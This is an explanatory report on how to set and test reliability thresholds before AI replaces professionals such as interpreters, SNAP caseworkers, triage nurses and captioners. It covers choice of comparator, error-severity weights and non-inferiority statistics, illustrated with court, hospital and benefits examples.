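# Reliability thresholds for replacing human professionals with AI in essential services

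## What is a reliability threshold, and why is one needed before AI replaces a professional?

A reliability threshold is the level of measured performance that an AI system must reach before it may do a given task without a professional. Hospitals now need one for ordinary situations. Suppose a woman who speaks Spanish and almost no English comes to an emergency department with stomach pain. An interpreter can be there in an hour, but the doctor has a translation app that can start now. If the app is good enough, waiting for the interpreter delays care unnecessarily and may be dangerous, but if it isn't, the doctor may record an incorrect medical history without doctor or patient noticing. Nobody can judge the app's reliability at the bedside, so someone has to test it beforehand, after deciding what result would be good enough.

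Courts, benefit agencies and telephone relay services (which turn phone calls into text for people who cannot hear them well) face similar decisions about whether to replace professionals with AI. The professionals who could be replaced are interpreters, benefits caseworkers, triage nurses and captioners.

### What the four professionals do

All professionals make mistakes, most of which are harmless. A serious error is one that could change a person's treatment, legal position, income or safety.

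An interpreter translates speech between two people who don't share a language, without adding or omitting anything, and stops the conversation when a phrase could mean two things. In the United States, much of this work is for people with limited English proficiency, the legal term for those who do not speak, read or understand English well. Two national bodies certify medical interpreters, both requiring at least 40 hours of specialist training, and courts run their own exams. Getting a single verb wrong can be a serious error, because if a patient says she takes a blood thinner and the interpreter says she has stopped, the surgeon may operate while she is at risk of serious bleeding.

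A benefits caseworker decides whether a household qualifies for help and how much it gets. In the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps), that means interviewing the applicant, checking pay stubs and rent, and applying rules that vary with household size, age and immigration status. The job requires no license, and agencies train their own staff. Federal law reserves the SNAP eligibility decision for public employees hired on merit. A caseworker who counts wages from a job that ended last month can cost a family its grocery money. Overpayment can also be serious, because the agency may later ask for the money back.

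Triage nurses sort arriving patients by urgency in a few minutes, before anyone has made a diagnosis. They are registered nurses, usually with emergency experience, and most American emergency departments have them rate each patient on a five-level scale. The most serious error is under-triage, which means rating a case as less urgent than it is. For example, a patient whose heart attack feels like indigestion may be sent to the waiting room. Over-triage, which means rating a case as more urgent than it is, mostly harms other patients further back in the queue.

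On a captioned telephone call, the captioner listens to the hearing party and repeats the words into speech-recognition software trained on the captioner's voice. The captioner corrects the text as it goes out to the other party's screen. The relay company does the training and testing. In a serious error, the screen might show "fifty" when a pharmacist says "fifteen milligrams."

Licenses and examinations are thresholds of a kind, but giving an AI system the same exam as a person is not enough. Examiners test people on a few skills and assume the rest. They can assume, for example, that a nurse who passes will also notice when she has not understood a patient, and will get help. An AI system can score higher than the nurse without having that habit, so its test has to check for it directly.

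### The five parts of a threshold

"The app is 95% accurate" does not specify the app's task, what counted as accurate, or whether 95% is good enough, so it is not a threshold. A usable threshold has five parts.

1. The task. Taking a history from a Spanish-speaking adult is one task, and explaining a surgical consent form to a Vietnamese-speaking one is another. A pass on the history is weak evidence about the consent form. The same goes for groups of users: when Michigan began using AI on SNAP cases, the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked whether the tool makes mistakes on complicated applications or those from second-language speakers, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026).

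2. The measure, meaning what the testers count. Captioning companies often use word error rate: the words wrongly substituted, omitted or inserted, divided by the words actually spoken. By that measure "fifty" for "fifteen" weighs exactly as much as a missing "um." A measure built on serious errors would separate them, though people then have to judge which errors are serious.

3. The comparator, which is whatever the testers measure the AI against. It could be a certified professional, the service people now get, or no service at all, and an app that loses badly to a certified interpreter may still beat an hour of gestures.

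4. The required level. This is the number itself, such as no more than one conversation in 100 with a serious error. It can also be relative, such as no more serious errors than the comparator makes.

5. The confidence with which a test must show that level. Short tests flatter bad systems. An app that makes a serious error in one conversation out of 20 will still get through a 20-conversation test without a single one about 36% of the time. Even a clean record proves less than it seems to. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, a test of AI on freelance work, rechecked 50 comparisons for cases where graders had wrongly failed the AI. They found none, and could conclude only that the rate was at most 5.8%, with 95% confidence.

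For the hospital at night, a complete threshold might require the app to make serious errors in no more than one conversation in 100 when taking histories from Spanish-speaking adults, and no more often than the hospital's certified interpreters do. A test would have to show both with 95% confidence. The figures are only for illustration.

Choosing the threshold is a judgment rather than a measurement, because statistics can't determine why one in 100 is tolerable and one in 50 is not. The hospital makes that judgment anyway when it switches the app on, but a written number gives patients, nurses and regulators something to dispute. Setting the number before the test also matters, because a buyer who has already paid for a system will find reasons to like whatever score comes back.

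### Assistance, review and replacement

The importance of the threshold depends on what the professional still does. When AI only assists, a person does the task with its help. Government Executive (2026) described such a tool for benefits caseworkers. The caseworker still decides the case, but can type in a policy question, such as how a change in a client's income affects benefits, and get a plain-language answer with cited sources.

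In replacement with human review, often called "human in the loop", the AI does the task and a person corrects or approves the result. Reviewers tend to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, so the AI and the reviewer need to be tested together. In full replacement, the AI does the task and no qualified human does it or checks the result before it takes effect. "Replacement" on its own means full replacement.

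A system can assist a professional and still perform some tasks alone. Michigan's Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA) checks SNAP cases for likely mistakes before approval. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that, according to a state spokesperson, the eligibility specialist remains responsible for every decision, so on paper MiCARA only assists. But MiCARA alone chooses which cases get a second look, and a wrong flag could delay a family's benefits even though a person signs the final decision. Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags correct cases. The safest reading is that each task the software performs unaided needs its own threshold, regardless of who makes the final decision.

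### Why the standard for consumer products is too weak

Companies release most software without a reliability threshold, and that is mostly fine. Bad products lose customers, which pushes their makers to improve. Someone who dislikes a music app's suggestions, for example, deletes the app. This works only when users can leave and can tell good from bad, and when their dissatisfaction has consequences for the provider. In essential services, each of these conditions is weak or missing.

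People who use essential services often cannot switch providers. An applicant for food assistance deals with one state agency, a defendant gets whatever interpreter the court provides, and a patient in an ambulance does not choose who performs triage. Telephone captioning is a partial exception in the United States, where users can switch between several companies.

Noticing the error is even harder. The Spanish-speaking patient and the English-speaking doctor can each check only the half of the conversation in their own language. A caption reader can't easily check the captions against the audio, because they use captions when the audio is hard to hear. The benefits applicant gets a letter stating an amount, perhaps without a clear explanation of how it was calculated. Economists call services like these credence goods, meaning that the buyer cannot judge their quality even after using them.

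The user bears most of the harm from errors. According to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, people wrongly denied benefits can go months without compensation, even if they regain eligibility. SNAP's payment error rate is the share of benefit money paid in the wrong amount, counting both overpayments and underpayments. As a finance writer quoted by Blake points out, this rate leaves out people who qualified and got nothing, whom the government counts separately. A state could therefore improve its official rate while turning away more eligible families. Neither market pressure nor the official rate will correct this, so the main protection is a test before deployment.

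### The pressure to replace people early

Agencies have been short of staff for years. In February 2024, the US Department of Agriculture warned 44 governors that their states were slipping on key benchmarks for food stamps. Route Fifty's *AI could help clear food stamp backlogs plaguing some states* (2024) found that states were already looking to AI because of worker shortages and outdated technology.

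The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, cut the federal contribution to SNAP's administrative costs and made each state's share of benefit costs depend on its payment error rate (Ballotpedia, *Implementation of Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program provisions*). The federal government used to pay for the benefits in full. Blake reports that most states with error rates of 6% or more will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15% of benefit costs, and the national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%. Based on that year's rates, 35 states could have to pay a share. Cost-sharing begins in October 2027, though Lieb (2026), in *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates*, notes that states above the threshold get another year to reduce their errors.

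These sums explain much of what states have done since. A state that issues $1 billion a year in benefits would owe $150 million in the top band, while Nevada's error-detection software cost about $1 million. The software gives each case a risk score so that workers can start with the most likely mistakes. West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same product and expects it to be fully running by early 2027. Florida's legislature approved $4 million for machine learning to lower the state's error rate. Beyond food assistance, Axios reports chatbots that answer questions about eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance program, and work in New Hampshire to streamline unemployment claims with Google's Gemini.

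These states have published little about how well their systems perform. Michigan's department told state senators in March 2026 that AI was helping it review more cases, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Blake reports 17,500 reviews in three months and $150,000 in potential payment errors, or a little under $9 per case reviewed. Nevada's vendor, SAS, reported that its system helped caseworkers identify $130,000 in monthly overpayments during the first two months, and the state says nobody has been wrongly denied or delayed as a result. These figures cover only what the software caught, and setting a threshold would also require knowing how many errors it missed and how many correct cases it flagged. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) calls the systems "untested," which may be slightly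 unfair if they were checked privately, but outsiders can't tell. The closest thing to a threshold in this debate comes from Amanda Renteria, who runs the nonprofit Code for America and told Axios that states should try a system in small counties first and watch for sharp drops in eligibility.

### What general progress in AI can and cannot settle

AI models have also improved so fast that an official may wonder whether a special test is still worth the trouble. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 freelance projects, each with a written brief, the files needed, and a human professional's finished work. Human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor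 Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and the company's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists it at 41.3% on high effort, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

That is a sixteenfold rise in about a year. In the 2025 tests, an AI attempt cost $2.34 on average, while the median project had cost $200 when a human did it.

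None of this shows whether an interpreter app is reliable. Much of the index consists of work such as video, 3D models and graphic design, and a system that does badly at animation might be excellent at triage. The index does include some transcription and interpretation projects, but they are supplied as files with a brief. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires dealing with a client, and they told the agents in their standard prompt not to ask any questions, whereas interpreters and triage nurses ask questions all day. High general scores don't even reliably predict performance on other office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on the research group Epoch AI's own tasks, and none met the group's standard for employees.

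More fundamentally, the index assumes that a client can tell when the AI has failed. One of its measures tracks how much AI lowers the cost of the whole bundle of projects. Where the AI's work isn't acceptable, the formula sets the AI's price to infinity, so the client pays the human's price for that project. An AI that fails on more than half of its projects can therefore still save the client money. This is reasonable for freelance work, where a client can open the file and see that the video lasts eight seconds instead of eight minutes. It doesn't suit captioned calls, because a reader who sees the wrong dose, "fifty," has no reason to doubt it and takes that amount.

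## Should AI be compared with the best professional, the usual service or no service?

Requiring an interpreting app to match a hospital's certified interpreters sounds cautious. But at three in the morning, with no interpreter on duty, the same rule can leave the woman with stomach pain describing it through her twelve-year-old son. Whether the app is good enough depends on what it replaces, and there are at least four reasonable things to compare it with:

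1. A certified professional, fully trained and working under normal conditions.
2. The average professional in the job, including the hurried and the barely trained.
3. The service people actually receive. In a hospital, that is a mixture of interpreters, long waits, relatives and no help at all.
4. The best available combination of human and AI, such as an app that hands over to a telephone interpreter when a conversation gets difficult.

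An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the app makes a serious error in 8% of histories. Suppose also that 100 Spanish-speaking patients arrive at night, and 40 get a staff interpreter, 40 rely on a relative and 20 get by with gestures and the doctor's school Spanish. If serious errors occur in 5% of histories with a staff interpreter, 15% of those with a relative and 25% of those with neither, the usual service produces 13 histories with serious errors.

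| Comparator | Histories with a serious error, per 100 | Does the app (8 per 100) pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Certified interpreter | 2 | No |
| Average staff interpreter | 5 | No |
| Service patients now receive | 13 | Yes |
| App with a telephone interpreter on call | 3 | No |

The app is the same in every row. If its vendor advertised that it cuts serious errors by more than a third, and the interpreters' union said it is worse than the average interpreter in the building, both claims would be true.

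The usual service varies by field. A benefits applicant may get a correct decision two months late, and someone who needs captions may not be able to make a phone call at all. The comparison should include delay, because even perfect interpreting is little use to a patient whose appendix burst before the interpreter arrived.

### How much worse are relatives and guesswork?

The most direct evidence comes from a small and fairly old study. *Errors of medical interpretation and their potential clinical consequences* (Flores, Abreu and Barone, 2012) analyzed audio recordings of 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families with limited English to the two largest pediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts. Twenty visits had a professional interpreter, 27 had an ad hoc interpreter and 10 had none. Flores explains in Physician's Weekly that the ad hoc interpreters included relatives, hospital employees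 and strangers from the waiting room.

The researchers counted 1,884 errors, about 33 per visit, and judged that 18% could have had clinical consequences. Giving a child a tablespoon of medicine instead of a teaspoon, for example, triples the dose. The share of errors with potential consequences was 12% with professionals, 22% with ad hoc interpreters and 20% with no interpreter.

These shares of errors don't measure how many dangerous mistakes occur per visit, and an interpreter who made hundreds of trivial slips would score well. The results on training are more informative. Professionals with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors, 2% of them potentially consequential. Those with less training made a median of 33, of which 12% were potentially consequential. Multiplying the medians by these percentages gives a rough estimate of one potentially consequential error every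 four visits for the better-trained group and four per visit for the other. Years of experience had no significant effect.

Both groups were professionals, so "as good as a professional" is too vague for a threshold. "As good as a certified professional" is only a little better, since certification requires as little as 40 hours of training. But splitting 20 visits by training leaves very few in each group, so the 2% is too uncertain to use as a precise target.

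Surprisingly, using relatives and bystanders to interpret also worked no better than having no interpreter. Only 10 visits had no interpreter, so the gap between 20% and 22% means little, and results for ad hoc interpreters vary with who is interpreting. *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters* offers this variation as an explanation for why its raters classed about half of all errors as important. According to the review *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients*, interpreters in an earlier Flores study of 13 visits left out questions about drug allergies, and one told a mother to put amoxicillin, an oral antibiotic, in her child's ears.

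Nápoles and colleagues (2015) found a clearer gap among adult patients. Ad hoc interpreters got 54% of speech segments wrong in some way, compared with 25% for professionals in the room and 23% for professionals on video.

### The case for comparing AI with what people actually get

The main argument for comparing AI with whatever service people would otherwise get, if any, is that they can't use a professional who isn't available. Interpreting in California's courts is an example.

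In August 2026, California Rural Legal Assistance and more than 30 other groups wrote to the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts. According to their letter, *Language Access in California Courts* (2026), a judicial officer in a Los Angeles eviction case refused to wait for the Spanish interpreter and ruled anyway. The tenant didn't understand what had happened until the interpreter arrived afterwards. In another eviction case, two judicial officers pressed a Cantonese-speaking tenant to go ahead without an interpreter, and at one point the court asked her own lawyer to interpret, although they shared no language. On its small claims page, Orange County tells people to find their own interpreter and suggests a friend or relative. The groups chose these examples to support their argument, so the letter can't show how common such problems are.

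Official figures can't show it either. The Judicial Council of California's *California Court Interpreter Workforce Study* (2025) concludes that the courts generally meet the need for Spanish interpreting, and certified or registered interpreters handled 98.6% of interpreted Spanish events in fiscal year 2023–24. But that percentage leaves out hearings that went ahead without an interpreter, like the eviction case. Anyone comparing AI with the service people actually receive would first have to count the people who received none, which courts apparently don't do.

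In other languages, even the official numbers show a shortage. Certified or registered interpreters covered 38% of events in Arabic, 31% in Mixteco (an indigenous language of Mexico) and 28% in Punjabi, for which the state had three such interpreters. So for most Punjabi speakers in court, the human alternative to an app is someone who hasn't passed the exam.

There is also an economic reason to worry about setting the standard too high. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (2026) models a policymaker who weighs patients' welfare against the income of providers, some of which comes from reviewing the AI's work. The "adoption gap" is the benefit to patients of using AI in one more case. In the model, it equals the provider's loss on that case divided by the weight the policymaker gives to patients. Once providers start to lose money, better AI widens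 the gap, because each improvement displaces more review income than it adds in savings. This result is theoretical and may not apply to interpreting as it does to health care. But professionals who would lose work have an interest in a demanding comparator, as vendors do in a lenient one.

### The case for the professional standard

In *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, Lopez Vera (2026) argues that routinely replacing interpreters with AI would normalize a lower standard of care for people who don't use English. In one of the essay's examples, a patient describes chest tightness with an idiom. A trained interpreter would ask what the patient meant, but the app translates the idiom as "discomfort" rather than "pressure," and the doctor puts off further tests.

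I think adopting the app as a hospital's official service would normalize the lower standard these patients already get. When a hospital fails to provide an interpreter, the patient can complain that it broke a rule. If the app is the official service, the patient has received what the policy promises and has weaker grounds for complaint.

The argument depends on the app being worse than a well-trained interpreter. If an app matched well-trained interpreters on serious errors in each language, the objection about accuracy would disappear, though the essay's concerns about privacy and accountability would remain. The argument therefore supports comparing apps with well-trained interpreters better than it supports a permanent ban. Lopez Vera also expressly sets aside whether AI is better than no interpretation, and accepts it as a supplement when no professional is available, so the two sides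 disagree less than they seem to.

A related argument is that an agency shouldn't benefit from a low baseline it created. If it underfunds a service for years, the service gets worse, and almost any machine then looks like an improvement. The workforce study offers some support for this. California's standard rate for a certified contract interpreter is $350 a day, while federal courts pay $566. The number of interpreters employed by the courts fell from 799 to 673 in three years, and around 30% of the main staff positions were vacant in mid-2024. In October 2026, San Francisco's court interpreters planned a half-day walkout over stalled contract talks. Solinsky Duryea (2026), in *S.F. court interpreters set to walk out today over ‘unfair labor practices’*, reported that it would leave some people without language help. An app compared with the service that morning would have looked much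 better than one compared with a fully staffed service.

Closing the gap might not cost much. The study's estimates for the ten languages most in need add up to 75 extra interpreters. At Sacramento's total compensation of about $161,000 each, they would cost $12 million a year, compared with the roughly $135 million the state already provides for court interpreting. The $12 million is a minimum because it ignores how far apart California's courthouses are.

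Underfunding is only one cause of the shortage, though, and money can't produce interpreters quickly. Fewer than 10% of candidates passed the oral exam before the council introduced special training for people who had nearly passed. About a third of credentialed interpreters are 65 or older. Taken literally, the argument would also mean punishing the agency by denying the app's help to the Punjabi speaker, who did nothing to cause the shortage.

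It would be better to use different baselines for different decisions. When staff are deciding how to help the person at the counter today, they should compare the app with the help that person would otherwise get. When the agency wants to cut interpreter posts, it should have to show that the app matches the service the agency was supposed to provide. California's 2015 language plan could serve as that standard. According to the legal-aid groups, it called for qualified interpreters in all court-ordered and court-operated programs by 2020.

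### Do stopgaps become permanent?

California's uncertified interpreters are a useful precedent, because courts may use them only when no certified or registered interpreter is available. Overall, reliance on this stopgap seems to have changed little. The number of uncertified interpreters working in the courts rose by 51% between fiscal years 2020–21 and 2023–24, from 309 to 468, but total interpretations rose by 62% over the same period. The first of those years fell in the pandemic, and demand grew as courts reopened.

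Uncertified interpreters are more common for some languages. They handled 72% of Punjabi events in 2023–24, so they are the normal service for that language even though they are meant to be an exception. Courts also kept a translation app, intended as a last resort at public counters, for nearly six years before dropping it in April 2026.

Stopgaps can also become less common over time. In the 1990s, according to *Linguistic Barriers in U.S. Neuropsychological Assessment*, only 15% of medical encounters with patients who needed language help involved a professional interpreter, while 39% relied on ad hoc interpreters and 46% had no help. Ad hoc interpreting remained common in some regions into the early 2010s and has since declined as its harms became better known. Federal rules now bar hospitals from relying on bilingual relatives, especially children, except in emergencies.

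AI may be harder to replace with a professional interpreter than a relative who speaks some English would be, because it is cheap and always available. It could also reduce the supply of professionals. Educators told the Judicial Council's researchers that new interpreters often see court work as unstable, partly because they expect AI to reduce demand. If enough of them choose other careers, the shortage that justified the app will become permanent, even if the app never becomes good enough to replace an interpreter.

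### One threshold for "instead of nobody" and another for "instead of a professional"

People who speak of a right to an interpreter and people who count harms are mostly answering different questions, though they often seem to reject each other's method. The right defines what the agency owes, while comparing harms helps the agency choose among the options available tonight. The two conflict only if the agency treats the best option tonight as everything it owes.

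The legal-aid groups quote the US Justice Department's definition of "meaningful access," which requires language help to be accurate, timely and effective, and access to be "not significantly restricted, delayed, or inferior" compared with what English speakers get. This minimum doesn't depend on how bad the current service is. The definition also counts delay as a failure, so an agency can't meet it by making everyone wait for the ideal interpreter.

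Separate thresholds would put this into practice. In the invented hospital, if the app replaces every form of help, 8 patients in 100 have a history with a serious error. If it serves only the 60 who now have no interpreter, the figure is 6.8. Full replacement would improve the hospital's average but make serious errors more common among the 40 patients who already had an interpreter. A single comparison with the usual service would hide this.

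Even when the alternative is no interpreter, an app should have to meet a reliability threshold, because it could easily be worse than nothing. A doctor without an interpreter knows that she has understood very little, and may order a scan or keep the patient overnight. An app that produces fluent but wrong answers takes away that caution, a danger that Lopez Vera calls the "confidence illusion." A fair test would therefore compare a doctor using the app with one who knows she is guessing, and would assess what each doctor does next as well as the accuracy of the interpreting. An Australian opinion article in InSight+ (2026) makes a similar point about human interpreters, that what matters is whether the communication worked, and booking an interpreter doesn't prove that it did.

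"Nobody" also needs a strict definition, because the agency controls who is available. California's courts used video or other remote interpreting for only 3% of interpretations in 2023–24. Orange County, with more than 55,000 interpretations that year, recorded 0.0%. A court like that can't credibly claim that no Punjabi interpreter was available if it never tried to find one remotely. The legal-aid groups describe dropped calls and poor audio in remote interpreting, but in the study by Nápoles and colleagues, professionals on video were about as accurate as those in the room. Haynes (2026), in *AI and Language Access in Health Care*, puts telephone interpreting at roughly $2 to $5 a minute, so interpreting for a 20-minute medical history would cost about $40 to $100. *Designing Beyond Language* (2025) suggests that spending on interpreter access may sometimes help patients sooner than a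 new AI tool.

Combining AI with a human also matters here. A translator can correct an AI's draft of written material before a patient sees it. Live speech leaves no time for that, as Haynes points out, so the human has to be on call instead. One large vendor, LanguageLine, already sells an automated interpreter that can pass the conversation to a person. Hospitals that can buy such a service have an option besides relying on an app alone or having no interpreter.

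Courts already have rules of this kind for people. Before using an uncertified interpreter, a California judge must find good cause on the record and find that the person is qualified. Since January 2025, an uncertified interpreter can work in any one court for at most 45 days a year in Spanish, or 75 in other languages, unless a judge extends the limit. A stated reason, a minimum standard and a cap that makes overuse visible would be sensible protections for an AI stopgap too. But they need to be enforced, and the legal-aid groups report that judges frequently skip the qualification step when a relative interprets.

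Something similar is happening with court records. In June 2026, two legal nonprofits asked California's Supreme Court to entitle low-income civil litigants to an electronic recording when no live court reporter is available, according to Law360's *Court Reporter Shortage A 'Crisis,' Calif. Supreme Court Told*. By November, people in certain cases in LA County could request an official recording if there was no official reporter and they couldn't afford a private one, according to *LA County courts are making it easier to request recordings* (Dangelantonio, 2026). The comparison makes AI interpreting look slightly better than it is, because someone can replay a recording and correct the transcript, whereas a mistranslated answer may already have decided the hearing.

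Health care has less room for this approach. According to Haynes's summary of federal guidance, AI may supplement translation work but can't replace a human interpreter in clinical, legal or consent-related settings. This protects the professional standard but offers little help when no interpreter is available. A separate threshold for those cases would fill the gap, provided someone sets a maximum wait for each task. An hour is far too long for a patient with chest pain, but a small claims court can usually postpone a hearing by a few days.

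## How is a threshold calculated, and how much testing does it take to show that a system meets it?

The simplest threshold would let AI take over once it makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, but this would give a mistranslated greeting the same weight as a mistranslated drug dose.

Suppose human interpreters make a minor error in 10% of conversations and a serious one in 0.5%, while an AI makes minor errors in 4% and serious ones in 1%. Suppose also that a minor error costs one unit of harm and a serious error costs 200. To get the expected harm per case, multiply the frequency of each type of error by its severity and add up the results:

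- Humans: (0.10 × 1) + (0.005 × 200) = 1.1
- AI: (0.04 × 1) + (0.01 × 200) = 2.04

The AI makes about half as many errors but does almost twice as much harm. Serious errors account for 98% of that harm, so halving the minor errors would only reduce the total from 2.04 to 2.02.

### Who decides how bad an error is?

The figure of 200 is invented, but in this example the AI does more harm as long as a serious error is more than 12 times as bad as a minor one. People who disagree about whether the right number is 50 or 500 may easily agree that it is more than 12, so it makes sense to work out the break-even point before arguing about the exact weight.

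Some weights in real use are close to that point. Many translation buyers score work with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). *Preliminary Stage*, an MQM tutorial, gives default penalties of 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a severe one. But *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) gives MQM's suggested weights as 1, 5 and 10. The European Parliament's translation service uses 50, 150 and 1,500, according to the Directorate-General for Translation's *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024). In medicine, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a safety test for AI medical advice, weights mild, moderate and severe harm at 1, 8 and 24.

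| Weights from | Worst error compared with a minor one | Human harm per case | AI harm per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* | 10 times | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Wu and colleagues | 24 times | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| *Preliminary Stage* | 25 times | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Directorate-General for Translation | 30 times | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| The invented example | 200 times | 1.10 | 2.04 |

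The AI narrowly wins with the lowest weight and loses with all the others. None of the four real sets of weights seems to come from measuring harm. Wu and colleagues searched for weights that kept their ranking of AI models stable, which is sensible for a ranking but doesn't show that severe harm is 24 times as bad as mild harm.

*Preliminary Stage* leaves the weights to the manager of each translation project, because an error that is critical in one project may be minor in another. A hospital could ask clinicians which mistakes change treatment, and ask patients how serious the effects are for them, since patients are better placed to judge that. The vendor should not help set the weights, since it could choose ones that suit its product.

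Sorting errors into categories also takes judgment. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) uses fixed rules, which no clinician had reviewed, to rate a tenfold overdose as worse than a tenfold underdose. That is often right, but a patient with sepsis can die if given a tenth of the antibiotic they need. Wu and colleagues had three physicians rate each possible action and counted an error as severe only if all three agreed. This prevents one alarmist rater from inflating the count of severe errors, but it makes every system look safer than a majority vote would.

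Graders must also look for omissions, which made up more than 80% of the severe errors in the same study. The study includes May and June 2026 tests of 20 language models and four clinical search tools.

Even with good weights, a long sample can pass despite a dangerous error. Under the European Parliament's formula, one critical error of a type with weight 1 removes all 100 points in a sample of 1,500 characters, but only 10 points in a sample of 15,000. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) reports this effect in a test on the ancient Greek medical writer Galen. Six AI translations passed with scores between 87 and 94, but failed when the researchers applied a second rule under which any critical error meant failure.

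I would require a system's expected harm to be no worse than the comparator's, and I would also set a separate ceiling on serious errors. Without that ceiling, a system could make up for serious errors by doing better on minor matters. The ceiling can't be zero, because the human professionals in essential services make serious errors too.

### How does a non-inferiority test work?

Comparing an AI with a professional raises a problem that drug regulators have faced for decades. A new drug may be cheaper or easier to take than the old one, and the regulator wants to know that it isn't much worse. The usual method is a non-inferiority test:

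1. Before the test, fix the non-inferiority margin, which is the largest shortfall against the comparator that is acceptable.
2. Test both on comparable cases and estimate the difference between them.
3. Calculate a 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true differences that fit the results reasonably well.
4. Pass the new option only if the whole interval lies within the margin.

Suppose a hospital will accept an app only if its rate of serious errors is at most one percentage point higher than the interpreters' rate. The hospital tests each on 1,000 conversations and finds serious errors in 2.3% of the app's and 2.0% of the interpreters'. The app's rate is 0.3 points higher, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1.0 point lower to 1.6 points higher. The app fails because its error rate could still be more than one point higher than the interpreters'. With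 the same percentages in 5,000 conversations each, the interval would run from 0.3 points lower to 0.9 points higher, and the app would pass.

A vendor could truthfully say that the smaller test found "no significant difference" between the app and the interpreters. That is a much weaker claim, and the easiest way to get that result is to run a tiny test.

A system can also pass while being worse than what it is compared with. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, illustrates a case in which a new drug meets the standard even though the trial shows it is worse than the old one. If the hospital tested 50,000 conversations each and found rates of 2.6% and 2.0%, the interval would run from 0.4 to 0.8 points worse, so the app would pass despite almost certainly being worse.

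Tighter margins require more conversations. If the app and the interpreters both truly make serious errors in 2% of conversations, the hospital needs about 3,100 conversations from each for an 80% chance that the app will pass with a margin of one percentage point. Halving the margin quadruples the number, to about 12,300 from each.

### How large a margin is defensible?

This cost makes it tempting to choose whatever margin the budget can support. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns against defining an "arbitrary achievable margin." If no feasible trial can meet the proper standard, the agency wants the sponsor to say so.

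In *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness*, the FDA shows how to derive a margin from evidence. In past trials, streptokinase, an older clot-dissolving drug, had lowered the death rate after heart attacks by 2.6 percentage points, or 2.1 points on a cautious estimate. The agency decided that a new drug, reteplase, could lose no more than half of the 2.1 points, so the margin was 1.05 points. Reteplase met this margin, and the agency approved it.

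Applying this method unchanged to interpreting would be dangerous. In the invented hospital of the previous section, a staff interpreter cuts serious errors from 25% of histories to 5%. Allowing an app to lose half of that 20-point benefit would set the limit at 15%. An app that made serious errors in 14% of histories, almost three times the interpreters' rate, could then pass. The EMA points out that a large benefit from the existing treatment doesn't make a large loss acceptable.

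It is better to express the margin as a number of people. If the hospital has 10,000 interpreted conversations a year, a margin of one percentage point allows up to 100 extra serious errors in that time. Someone at the hospital should be willing to defend that number to patients. The EMA recommends consulting experts or patient representatives, especially when there is little evidence.

AI researchers often use a margin of two percentage points. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes its two-point margin as stricter than those in large drug trials, which allowed 8 points for a reduced antibiotic course in children and 3.5 for a blood thinner. But margins on different outcomes aren't comparable. If interpreters make serious errors in 0.5% of conversations, a two-point margin could pass an app that makes four times as many, and a ten-point margin could pass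 one that makes twenty times as many. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) also uses two points for accuracy, partly because its comparisons couldn't reliably detect smaller differences. It sensibly advises a smaller margin where a wrong action would be much worse than sending the case to a human for review.

Another approach sets the margin by how much human experts disagree. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025) does this for software that detects seizures in newborns, using the smallest of several limits drawn from comparing experts with one another. This ties the margin to real practice, but in fields where experts disagree a lot, it could make the test too easy for the AI to pass.

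The two regulators differ on whether other advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA allows a wider margin if a drug has shown an important advantage, such as better safety. In its draft, the EMA rejects assumed advantages as a reason and asks sponsors to demonstrate them separately. The EMA's rule suits AI better, because vendors will promise speed, and a hospital can measure speed and count the harm from delay directly without relaxing its limit on mistranslations.

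Careless testing is a further risk because it tends to hide differences. This makes a bad drug look as good as the old one in a non-inferiority trial, whereas in an ordinary trial it makes a good drug look useless. Easy conversations and inattentive graders would hide an app's faults in the same way. One safeguard is to plant known errors in some transcripts and see how many the graders find. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* uses this technique on AI graders, with eight types of planted fault, including actions for the wrong patient.

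### How many cases does it take to show that serious errors are rare?

A ceiling on serious errors needs a different calculation, because a good system may make none during the test. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of *n* cases in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence limit is the highest rate that would still produce a test with no serious errors at least 5% of the time, and it is very close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

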